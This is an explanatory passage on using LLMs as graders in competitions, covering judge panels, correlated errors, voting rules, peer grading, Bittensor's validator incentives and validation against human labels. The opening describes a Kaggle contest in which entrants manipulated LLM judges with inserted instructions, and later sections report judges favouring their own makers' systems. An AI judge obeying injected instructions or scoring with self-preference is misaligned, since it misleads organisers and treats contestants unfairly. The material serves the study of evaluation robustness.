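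### A contest to make judges disagree

Kaggle ran a competition on manipulating LLM judges, "LLMs - You Can't Please Them All", in which entrants wrote essays meant to make several judges disagree.

The simplest measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the scores for one essay. On a scale from 0 to 9, scores of 9, 9 and 0 from three judges have a standard deviation of 4.2, the largest possible, while 6, 6 and 5 have one of about 0.5. If a contest rewarded only this number and one judge was much stricter than the others, an entrant could do well by submitting nearly the same essay every time. A sound rule would therefore also require each judge's scores to vary between essays, and would penalise repetition and text that isn't proper English.

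Making the judges disagree is in one respect harder than getting high scores from them. All the judges read the same essay, so if they all followed an inserted instruction, they would all give the same score. The entrant therefore needs a text that affects the judges differently. The null-model experiment shows that such texts exist, since the one that usually won with GPT-4 had almost no effect on the Llama judges. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* draws on solutions from the Kaggle contest to study prompt injection, which suggests that at least some entrants used it.

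A subtler approach is to exploit differences in taste between judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examines how 87 attributes of an answer, including persuasiveness, confidence and humour, relate to the verdicts of LLM judges. Even when two judges chose opposite winners, they usually agreed about the attributes. Where both rated the answers as differing in persuasiveness, they agreed on which was more persuasive about 85% of the time, and for humour they agreed 92% of the time. The judges apparently identified the same attributes but weighted them differently, so an entrant could split them with an essay whose humour one judge rewards and another penalises.

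## Panels of graders and second opinions

LLM judges differ in taste, as the Kaggle contest showed, so an organiser might use several at once. If one overrates humour or misreads a sentence, the others can outvote it. An organiser who has used only one judge may want a second opinion from another maker's model before publishing a result. Both precautions depend on the judges making different mistakes.

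### The case for a panel

Suppose three judges each pick the better of two translations 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, it would be right 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. But if each of the three judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single judge and is right only 35% of the time.

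Verga and colleagues applied the idea of a grading panel to LLM judges in 2024. Their panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). A panel also dilutes self-preference. If one of nine judges scores its own model 9 points too high, the panel's average rises by only 1 point.

### Correlated errors

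The calculation changes if the judges tend to be wrong about the same items. Suppose each judge's error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* judges then has this variance:

variance of the average = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With independent judges, it would be just *v* / *n*. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

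effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If *r* is 0.44, three judges count for 1.6 votes, five for 1.8 and nine for 2.0. A hundred would count for only 2.2, because the total cannot exceed 1 / *r*, which is about 2.3 here.

Kohli measured this with nine LLMs from seven makers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tests used questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human answer. The fourth test was RewardBench, the collection of answer pairs mentioned earlier.

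The *r* in Kohli's formula is the average correlation between two judges' errors. This differs from how often they agree, since two judges who are nearly always right will agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 items. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 9. If they are both wrong on 18, the correlation is (0.18 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.43.

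The correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench, which gives 1.99 effective votes. Kohli's headline figure of 2.18 comes from MNLI, one of the sentence tests, where the correlation was 0.391.

The number of effective votes doesn't directly show how often the majority will be right. To find out what correlation cost the panel, Kohli simulated judges that made the same kinds of errors equally often, but independently of each other:

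| Test | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel majority | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel was clearly worse than its best member on three tests and about equal to it on the fourth. A panel can still help, because an organiser without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

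Some items are harder than others, which makes errors coincide even if the judges have nothing in common. Kohli's simulation allowed for this by sorting the items into three levels of difficulty, according to how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI with three levels, and 13.5% with ten. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to what is hard for a machine, so the true share could be larger. Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these tests, about twice as many as the nine LLMs.

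Choosing judges from different makers did little to reduce the correlation on MNLI. It was 0.44 for two models from the same maker and 0.39 for two from different makers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different makers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

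Weighting the judges didn't recover much either. Kohli tried Dawid–Skene, which resembles the judge-aware ranking method described earlier and can also treat agreement as accuracy. On MNLI it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. Weighting by measured accuracy, which requires human labels, raised the result only from 72.0% to 72.2%. A third method, based on the correlations themselves, closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

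An organiser can still save money by using fewer judges. Five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as nine on MNLI, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Second opinions on a ranking

Errors on single items matter less in a competition if they cancel out over many prompts. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, by Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim, therefore examines conclusions about whole systems. It considers how much more likely people are to agree with one judge's finding that system P is better than system Q when a judge from another maker finds the same.

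Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, prompt, sample and analysis code before requesting the verdicts. They used 4,000 battles (user-judged comparisons) from Chatbot Arena, covering 33 pairs of systems drawn from nine. Five LLM judges assessed each battle in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

| Judge | Kappa with the voters | Tau with the voters' ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order (of 36) |
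|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

The median kappa was 0.22, partly because the sample excluded battles that users had called ties. The judges still called ties in 12–22% of battles, and each of these therefore counted as a disagreement.

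The researchers predicted that the rankings would be good despite low agreement on individual verdicts, with a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. Only Flash-Lite and Haiku produced rankings close to the voters' from mediocre verdicts. The majority vote of the five judges ranked the systems less accurately than either of those two did alone, much as Kohli's panel did worse than its best member.

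Luna's ranking was poor probably in large part because it favoured Anthropic's systems. In battles involving one Anthropic system, it gave that system a score 24.5 percentage points higher than the voters did. The voters had ranked the three Anthropic systems last, so a bonus of this size was bound to change the order. Of the other judges, Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's systems by 10 and 7 points, while Haiku, also an Anthropic model, marked them down by 10.

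### What the second judge added

To measure the value of a second opinion, Han and Kim selected the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes clearly favoured one side. A judge reached a conclusion about a pair if its own win rate differed from 50% by more than chance would explain. Precision is the share of these conclusions that matched the human one, and coverage is the share of the 23 pairs for which there was a conclusion at all. They compared three inexpensive judges from different makers:

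| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions reached (of 23) | Matching the human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, a single judge had a precision of 0.80, and a pair of agreeing judges had 0.90. The gain was statistically significant and confirmed the researchers' prediction.

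However, it came entirely from Luna. Haiku and Flash-Lite were wrong about the same pair of systems, so checking one against the other changed nothing. Checking Luna against either of them removed six of its seven wrong conclusions and kept all seven correct ones, so a second opinion would have helped an organiser who started with Luna a lot. But an organiser who started with Haiku and added Luna would have lost 15 correct conclusions without removing the wrong one, and coverage would have fallen from 100% to 35%.

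The organiser can't easily tell which of these has happened. When judges often disagree, at least one of them is unreliable, but the disagreements don't show which. Judges can also agree and be wrong, as Haiku and Flash-Lite were about the conclusion.

The choice of judge mattered more than the number of verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human preference with only 25 verdicts for 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more for eight of them. At every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts, Luna failed to reproduce the preference reliably for 16 pairs, Opus for eight and Sonnet for six. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels to choose the judge.

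The result is fragile. Nine systems are too few to show from the rankings alone whether a judge's errors were random or systematic. The gain in precision depends on one judge, and Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so it might have done better under other settings. The researchers had also registered a sixth judge, an open model, but dropped it after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They say this was because they didn't open another hosting account, but a fourth inexpensive judge could have raised or lowered the average gain.

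The voters' preferences aren't necessarily a measure of quality. Opus and Sonnet agreed with them less than the much cheaper Haiku did, but this may be because larger models give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than a casual user does. Their lower tau would then reflect a different standard. Han and Kim mention this possibility but didn't test it.

### When every judge disagrees with the voter

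The three inexpensive judges all chose a winner in 2,351 battles. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This resembles Kohli's result, but noise in the votes may also explain it. Each battle has only one vote, and if that user had unusual taste or clicked carelessly, every competent judge will disagree with it. Han and Kim think such noise plays a substantial part, because averaging the votes for each pair of systems left only one wrong conclusion that all three judges shared.

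Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (30 September 2026) that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Han and Kim write that twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 and agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

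That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often voters agree with each other. If 61% of users would prefer the better response in a typical battle, twelve perfect judges would match a single voter 61% of the time. If 80% of users would prefer it, perfect judges would match the voter 80% of the time, and a rate of 60.6% would mean that the unanimous panel was right in only about 68% of battles. Arena would need several votes on the same battle to distinguish the two cases.

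Kohli's data have that advantage, with 100 human answers per item. On MNLI, a sentence-comparison test, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers differed from the most common human one. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have differed. Unanimous panels therefore make shared mistakes, although this result doesn't establish how often they do so when grading chatbot answers. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the other 681 items.

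### Majority, unanimity and veto

So far, the judges have mostly voted by majority, which suits a choice between two answers. Other rules can work better when a panel decides whether a single output is acceptable. Under unanimity, one objection is enough to reject the output, while a minority veto sets the threshold somewhere between one judge and a majority.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, shows why the threshold matters. Fourteen LLMs each wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and all fourteen then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

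A judge this lenient can look accurate because most outputs are valid. Suppose it accepts 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of system P's outputs are valid, the judge accepts 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 75% = 93.9% of its outputs, which is close to the true 90%. If only 60% of system Q's outputs are valid, the judge still accepts 87.6% of them. The systems then differ by about 6 points in the judge's results, although the true difference is 30 points.

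A majority can't repair this, because each judge is wrong about most invalid outputs and Condorcet's effect works in reverse. For a panel of 14 such judges with independent errors, the three rules would give:

| Rule | Objections needed | Valid outputs accepted | Invalid outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 | 56% | 98% |
| Minority veto | 4 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Majority | 8 | almost 100% | 1% |

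Real judges share errors, so the actual percentages would differ, but the study found the same pattern. AICET measured the gap between a model's estimated quality and its quality according to human annotators. In the worst case, majority voting reduced this gap only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while a veto by at least 4 of the 14 judges reduced it to 2.8%. The veto also handled missing verdicts better, which mattered because about 9.7% of the judges' outputs were absent or malformed.

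The threshold of four suits these fourteen judges on this task. A panel of stricter judges would reject too many good outputs under the same rule, so an organiser needs some human labels to choose the threshold. With enough labels, it may be better to correct the estimate directly. For a single judge the correction is:

share of valid outputs = (share accepted − share of invalid outputs accepted) / (share of valid outputs accepted − share of invalid outputs accepted)

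For system P above, this gives (0.939 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.9, the true value. AICET's version estimates each judge's leniency from human annotations of five models' feedback, which took about 200 hours to produce. It reduced the largest error to 1.2%. The calculation corrects a contestant's total score but doesn't identify which of its outputs are invalid. It also assumes a judge is equally lenient towards every contestant, which self-preference would violate.

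Requiring graders to agree unanimously makes sense when accepting a bad output is much worse than rejecting a good one. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, applied this rule to database queries written by LLMs. A wrong query can corrupt an analysis without anyone noticing, while a rejected one goes to a human reviewer. They formed every committee of one to six judges from six open models and accepted a query only if all members called it correct. Small committees of strong models let through fewer wrong queries while still passing many correct ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the committee.

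Requiring a unanimous vote also helps less when the judges' errors are correlated. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of correct queries and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, they unanimously accept 73% of the correct queries and only 2.7% of the wrong ones. If they always make the same mistakes, they still accept 30% of the wrong ones, so the organiser gains nothing by paying for more than one judge.

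When a competition ranks systems by pairwise comparison, a majority or an average is the natural choice, because wrongly favouring one system is as bad as wrongly favouring the other. A veto would require treating one of the two answers as the default. Vetoes work better for finding defects, such as translations in the wrong language or summaries with invented facts, especially if the judges are known to be lenient. Unanimity suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as announcing a winner, provided that people decide cases where the judges disagree.

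The rules also differ in how easy they are to manipulate. To get a bad output past a unanimous panel, a contestant has to fool every judge, while under a majority rule the contestant only has to fool half of them or slightly more. But unanimity also lets a single judge block any output it is biased against, and a veto by four lets four judges do so. This is especially dangerous when the panel's members, or their makers, are also contestants.

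## Competitors who grade each other

When contestants' own models are used as graders, they can influence their rivals' scores. Some researchers nevertheless propose replacing the outside grader by having every contestant grade every other and combining the grades into a ranking. The organiser doesn't have to choose a judge, and no single model's preferences decide the result. But contestants may make the same errors, and may have a reason to grade dishonestly.

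### The Language Model Council

*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 LLMs write a test, take it and judge the answers. The task was to give advice on personal conflicts, where people often disagree about which answer is best. Each model turned five short scenarios into detailed dilemmas and answered all 100. Every model also compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline, Qwen-1.5-32B, seeing the pair in both orders. A Bradley–Terry model turned the verdicts into a ranking.

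The researchers then asked 102 people to judge answers from nine of the models. The council's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.72 with the human one, meaning that the two disagreed on the order of five of the 36 pairs of models. The Chatbot Arena ranking at the time had a tau of only 0.33 with the human ranking, and the ranking from Arena's emotional conversations had 0.44, though Arena's voters were judging different questions.

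One judge, DBRX Instruct, matched the human ranking about as well as the whole council did (Spearman correlations of 0.917 and 0.92). But an organiser wouldn't have known in advance to pick DBRX. The council also separated 90.5% of the pairs of models by more than the margin of error, while DBRX alone separated 50.5%. Some of that gain comes from having 20 times as many verdicts, and the gain doesn't measure biases that the judges share.

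Individual biases mostly cancelled out. Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the council rated them, yet the ranking hardly changed when the researchers removed these self-assessments. Qwen-1.5-110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o, but Zhao and colleagues suspect it benefited because the baseline was a smaller model in the same series. More judges wouldn't have removed such a bias in the set-up, because they would all have used the same baseline.

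### Later peer rankings

*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 66 models. To place a new model, the models already on the list vote on whether it beats the one in the middle. They repeat the vote in the upper or lower half until they find its approximate position, then compare it with its closest neighbours. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of up to 0.97 with Chatbot Arena. Models that differ widely in ability are easy to rank, which makes this figure less impressive. LiveBench, which scores answers against a key and needs no judge, reached 0.925.

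Two features of the method favour the majority view. Yin and colleagues select questions on which the ranking of models resembles the average ranking over all questions. If most models share a mistake, this filter tends to discard the questions that would reveal it. The method also gives highly rated models more weight as judges, assuming that good contestants make good judges. The earlier evidence from mathematics and programming supports that assumption, but Zhao and colleagues found almost no relation between giving good advice and judging it well.

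Peer grading also seems to work best in subjects where competitions need it least, such as mathematics. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had six models rank one another's answers and combined the rankings with several voting rules. One of the best was the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the order that contradicts the individual rankings on the fewest pairs. The results matched human rankings most closely in mathematics and less closely in creative writing. On a set of general questions, the combined ranking for a single question had an average correlation of 0.37 with Chatbot Arena's overall ranking, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge. Even perfect judges would score below 1, because the best model overall doesn't give the best answer to every question.

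*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On questions with known answers, the scores models received from their peers correlated with accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on school mathematics. The scores models gave themselves on TruthfulQA correlated with accuracy at only 0.54.

The models also wrote 420 questions of their own, many of them open-ended. Only 346 were distinct, because the models kept proposing the same well-known puzzles. One of the researchers rated 540 of the answers, and these ratings correlated with the peer scores at 0.52. That figure compares individual answers while the higher figures compare whole models, so the gap doesn't prove that the peers were worse at judging open-ended answers. Still, the support for the open-ended ranking is much weaker and comes from a single annotator.

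Leaving out self-ratings, as Margalit and colleagues did, doesn't make the contestants impartial. With 12 contestants, each receives scores from 11 others. If one of them marks every rival down by 2 points out of 10, each rival's average falls by 0.18 points while its own stays the same, which could decide a close contest. The models in the study had no reason to do this, but a team with a prize at stake would. One remedy from the theory of peer selection is to divide the contestants into groups and ensure that no contestant's scores affect the rankings within their own group. Zhao and colleagues simulated hostile judges, but only ones that voted at random, which would do less damage than judges that voted strategically.

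### Bittensor's peer ranking

Bittensor gives its participants a direct financial reason to grade dishonestly. In the original design, described by Rao, in *Bittensor*, the network's white paper, machine intelligence has a price set by "other intelligence systems". Each participant, or peer, runs a model that uses the outputs of other peers' models. It then gives each of those peers a weight, ideally according to how much worse its own predictions would be without them. The network can't check how a peer arrived at its weights, so the payment rule has to discourage false ones. It works as follows:

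1. Each peer holds a stake, its share of the network's currency.
2. A peer's *rank* is the sum of the weights it receives, each multiplied by the stake of the peer that gave it.
3. A peer's *trusted stake* is the total stake of everyone who gives it any weight above zero.
4. The consensus term is C = σ(10 × (trusted stake − 0.5)), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model.
5. The peer's reward is proportional to its rank multiplied by C.

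A peer with backing from 60% of the stake has a C of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and one with backing from 40% has a C of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. Suppose a group of colluding peers (a "cabal") holds 40% of the stake, the honest peers hold 60%, and each group gives weights only to its own members:

| Group | Total rank | C | Rank × C | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest peers | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 80% |
| Cabal | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 20% |

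The consensus term halves the cabal's share of the rewards, which would otherwise be 40%. Because rewards add to stake, the cabal's position also weakens over time. This protection depends on the factor of 10. *Incentivizing Intelligence*, a 2022 description of the network by Steeves, Shaabana and colleagues, gives the formula without this factor, perhaps by oversight. In that version, the cabal would still receive about 38%.

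But the rule rewards the larger group, whether or not it is honest. If the cabal held 60% of the stake, it would collect the 80%. Rao therefore assumes that no group of colluders holds a majority. Even a minority can win if the honest peers are divided. If each honest peer had backing from only half of the honest stake, or 30% of the total, its C would be 0.12, and the cabal would collect about 60% of the rewards. To counter this, Rao makes peers set more weights until most rewards go to peers with majority backing.

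There is some evidence that early peer rankings reflected real ability. Steeves and colleagues describe a network of 4,096 peers that estimated each other's Shapley values, meaning how much a peer improves prediction on average when it joins different groups of others. The rankings they list for five models broadly rise with size. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, ranked about 50 times higher than GPT-2, with 117 million. However, these peers were predicting the next piece of a text, and the text itself provides the right answer, so the result doesn't show that peers can rank essays or conversations.

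### Validators and clipped scores

Bittensor later split its peers into miners and validators, so contestants no longer grade each other directly. Lui and Sun describe the mechanism as it stood in February 2025. Each validator divides a total weight of 1 among the miners. For each miner, the network finds the highest weight that validators with at least half of the stake have matched or exceeded, and lowers any weight above that level to match it. The original rule depended only on whether a peer had given another any weight, while the newer one uses the size of the weights.

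Suppose three validators score one miner:

| Validator | Stake | Weight given | Weight after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| V2 | 35% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| V3 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.12 |

V3 alone holds too little stake to set the limit, but V2 and V3 together hold 60%, so the limit is V2's 0.12. The miner's stake-weighted total falls from 0.232 to 0.112. Clipping the score is useful if the miner has bribed V3, but V3 may instead be the only validator that can read German and has noticed that every other miner mistranslated *schlüpfte*. The network clips V3's score in either case, and V3 loses income because validators earn more when their weights are close to the consensus.

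The majority here is a majority of stake, which very few people may hold. In data up to February 2025, Lui and Sun found that the richest 1% of wallets held a median of 90% of the stake in a subnet. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority.

Lui and Sun also compared rewards with "performance" and found only a weak correlation for miners, between 0.10 and 0.30. Their measure of performance is itself based on agreement among validators, so even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that the network rewards quality. Miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their own stake, at 0.50 to 0.80. Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, take this as a sign that stake drives earnings. But the reward formula they give doesn't include a miner's own stake, and successful miners may instead be accumulating stake from their earnings.

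### Copying other validators' scores

If validators are paid for agreeing with each other, a validator can copy the others' weights instead of grading. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developers, explains why this is profitable. A validator's income rises as its weight for a miner approaches the consensus, and any excess above the consensus earns nothing, so the consensus weights earn the most. An honest validator pays for grading and will usually differ a little from the consensus, so a copier can earn more for less effort. If many validators copy, an apparently broad consensus rests on few independent assessments.

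The main countermeasure is called commit-reveal. Each validator combines its weights with a random number and submits only a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the result. After a delay, it publishes the weights and the number, and anyone can check that they match the hash. During the delay, copiers have only older weights to work from. Without the random number, unchanged weights would produce the same hash each time, and a copier could recognise them.

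Opentensor used historical data to simulate a copier with 5% of the stake on 30 subnets, with delays of up to about a day. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay reduced the copier's income per unit of stake below that of the typical validator. On the other 10, including Subnet 1, none of the delays did. A copier could instead lend its stake to an honest validator, who keeps 18% as commission. Lending would pay better only if copying earned less than 82% of a typical validator's income, which happened on none of the 30 subnets.

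A delay hurts copiers only if the right weights change in the meantime. Opentensor's proof that copying loses assumes that the right weights change unpredictably from one round to the next. If the same miners stay on top for weeks, old weights are nearly as good as current ones. Longer delays also slow the discovery of good new miners, whom the network may remove before they have built up a score.

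Opentensor recommends commit-reveal for tasks where the miners' true performance eventually becomes known, such as weather forecasting. For text summaries and images, it proposes peer prediction, which pays validators according to how their ratings relate to other validators' ratings. In one version, two validators rate some of the same answers. They earn a point when they give the same answer matching ratings and lose one when their ratings of two different answers match.

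Suppose half of the answers are good, and two honest validators rating the same answer agree 80% of the time. When they rate different answers, their ratings match half the time by chance, so they earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points on average. If both lazily rate everything "good", their ratings always match, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

The scheme discourages that kind of laziness but still doesn't reward accuracy. If both validators call the longer half of the answers "good", they always agree when rating the same answer and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, more than the honest pair. Validators that use the same LLM judge would have the same advantage, because their errors are correlated, as in a panel. The ratings would also have to stay sealed, since copying a partner's ratings would also produce perfect agreement.

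Opentensor suggests a more direct method for future work, in which the network would occasionally insert outputs of known quality and penalise validators that score them wrongly. If one output in 100 is such a test, the penalty has to be about 100 times what a validator gains by cheating once to deter cheating. This method needs an outside standard, which peer grading was supposed to make unnecessary.

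### Subnet 1 and its reward models

Subnet 1 generates text, so its validators have no stored answers to compare with. At one time, they scored each answer with a stack of models:

score = (0.6 × reward-model score + 0.4 × preference score) × diversity × relevance × safety

The first two parts came from models trained on human preferences. The diversity score reduced the reward for repetitive answers, and the last two parts were filters that returned either 0 or 1. An answer with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 from the two models and a diversity score of 0.9 would receive (0.48 + 0.20) × 0.9 ≈ 0.61, or 0 if it failed either filter.

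Miners could optimise for this stack, as contestants can for any known grader. The reward model was public, so a miner could test many open chatbots on typical prompts and run the one that scored best, or train a chatbot on the reward model's own training data. Neither method would necessarily improve the answers for users.

Macrocosmos, the company that runs Subnet 1, has since proposed doing without such formulas. In *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks*, Quinque, Brady and Cruz (2026) argue that hand-built scoring rules restrict a network to narrow tasks and limit innovation, though they don't discuss the reward stack itself.

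### Generative Adversarial Mining

Their alternative is a guessing game, inspired by a way of training image generators in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each round has four steps:

1. A validator sets a task.
2. With equal probability, either a miner or a validator answers it.
3. A group of other miners reads the answer and guesses whether a miner or a validator wrote it.
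4. With *N* guessers, each correct one receives 1/*N* of a point, and the writer of the answer receives the rest.

If three of four guessers are right, each of them gets 1/4 of a point, and so does the writer. If all four are wrong, the writer gets the whole point. When the writer is a validator, the network destroys the writer's share, so miners as a group earn less when they fail to recognise a validator's answer.

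Validators get more time and better tools than miners, such as web search and code execution. Miners who want to pass as validators therefore have to find quicker ways to produce similar answers. Quinque and colleagues consider these efficient methods the valuable product of the game.

However, the game rewards miners for resembling the validator, which is the same as rewarding quality only when their answers would otherwise be worse than the validator's. Suppose the validator usually translates the caterpillar sentence as "The hungry caterpillar hatched". If a miner submits the more accurate "The very hungry caterpillar hatched", guessers may recognise the answer as the miner's, and it would then earn nothing, just as a recognisably worse answer would. Guessers can also use signs that have little to do with quality, such as length or formatting, and miners then have to copy those too. Giving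 validators more resources raises the standard that miners imitate but still gives miners no reason to exceed it.

Quinque and colleagues also argue that the game makes stable collusion impossible. Members of a cabal can tell each other which answers they wrote. If half of the miners collude and none of them wrote a particular answer, the probability that a validator wrote it rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If members can normally tell validators' answers from miners' 60% of the time, they do better by always guessing "validator" for answers that no member wrote, which is right 67% of the time. But this guess is wrong for every answer from a miner outside the cabal, and those miners collect the points. Quinque and colleagues calculate that outsiders always earn more than members, so members will want to leave.

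The formula for the cabal's accuracy seems to overstate the benefit of sharing information. When half of the miners collude and guessers are normally right 70% of the time, it gives an accuracy of about 73%. But the shared information helps only if it changes a guess, and in this case members do best by keeping their original guesses, which are right 70% of the time.

The larger problem is that the argument assumes members are free to leave. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that a cabal's members earn more than they would without one. One person who secretly runs 50 miners cares about the miners' combined income, and wouldn't mind if outsiders earned even more. The argument also assumes that validators are honest. A validator that told a favoured miner which answers were its own would let that miner guess correctly every time.

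A third claim is that scores quickly reflect skill. Quinque and colleagues calculate that, with 256 miners and groups of 100 guessers, the correlation between skill and points is above 0.9 after each miner has written one answer. They treat the 100 guesses about an answer as separate matches, but all the guessers read the same text, and an unusual answer may mislead most of them at once. A reliable score would probably take more rounds. "Skill" here means skill at the game, which includes imitating validators.

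Quinque and colleagues report that the method has run successfully on Subnet 1, and that Subnet 34 applies the idea to detecting AI-generated images and videos. The game suits Subnet 34 better, because that subnet's purpose is to tell real media from generated media. They give no measurements of whether the answers on Subnet 1 improved. Since they run that subnet themselves, the most useful evidence would come from outside judges blindly comparing its answers with those produced under another scoring rule.

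## Checking a grader against human judgement

Machine graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, so an organiser eventually has to compare a grader's verdicts with human ones. A few hundred human verdicts are often enough. The conclusions an organiser can draw depend on which outputs the people judge and how much those people agree with each other.

### The validation procedure

A sound check has five steps:

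1. Draw a stratified sample. This means sorting the outputs into groups, for example by language and by how strong the contestant seems, and drawing a set number from each group.
2. Have at least three people judge every sampled output without knowing which system wrote it or what the grader decided.
3. Measure how far these people agree with each other.
4. Compare the grader's verdicts with theirs, item by item.
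5. Rank the systems once by the human verdicts and once by the grader's, then compare the two rankings for the whole field and again for the leading systems.

A plain random sample would contain very few of the comparisons that decide a competition. If ten of sixty systems have a chance of winning, only 45 of the 1,770 pairs are between two possible winners, so a random sample of 400 pairs would include about ten such pairs.

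In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure for a benchmark of German law exams. For each of 15 exam tasks they took one solution by an unaided person, one by a person working with an LLM, and one by an LLM alone. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions blind. Each task's author also graded its solutions, but the researchers excluded those grades from the agreement figures because the author knew the intended answer.

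Even a small sample can expose a poor grader. If a grader matches people on 80 of 100 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 72% to 88%. With 400 verdicts and the same agreement rate, the interval would narrow to about 76% to 84%. Checking a ranking takes more labels, because the labels are divided among the systems.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

As the comparison with Arena's voters showed, even a perfect grader will disagree with people some of the time. Suppose two people each pick the better of two translations 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The table shows how often two graders would match such people:

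| Human label | Grader that is right 80% of the time | Perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| One person's verdict | 68% | 80% |
| Majority of three people | 74% | 90% |
| Majority of nine people | 79% | 98% |

A grader that matches a single person's verdicts 68% of the time is therefore as good as one of these people, even though 68% looks low. A grader can also exceed the rate at which two people agree, because a perfect grader would agree with a person more often than another person does.

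Collecting several human verdicts per item raises the maximum agreement a grader can reach and makes a good grader easier to tell from a mediocre one. But the calculation assumes that every item has a right answer and that people don't share their mistakes. If most people prefer the longer of two answers for no good reason, a majority vote of nine people will repeat the error.

The ceiling set by human agreement varies widely between tasks. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured human agreement on 20 sets of labelled items with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to Cohen's kappa that works for any number of raters. Alpha ranged from 0.01 for preferences between synthetic voices to 0.90 for judgements about loneliness.

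### The alternative annotator test

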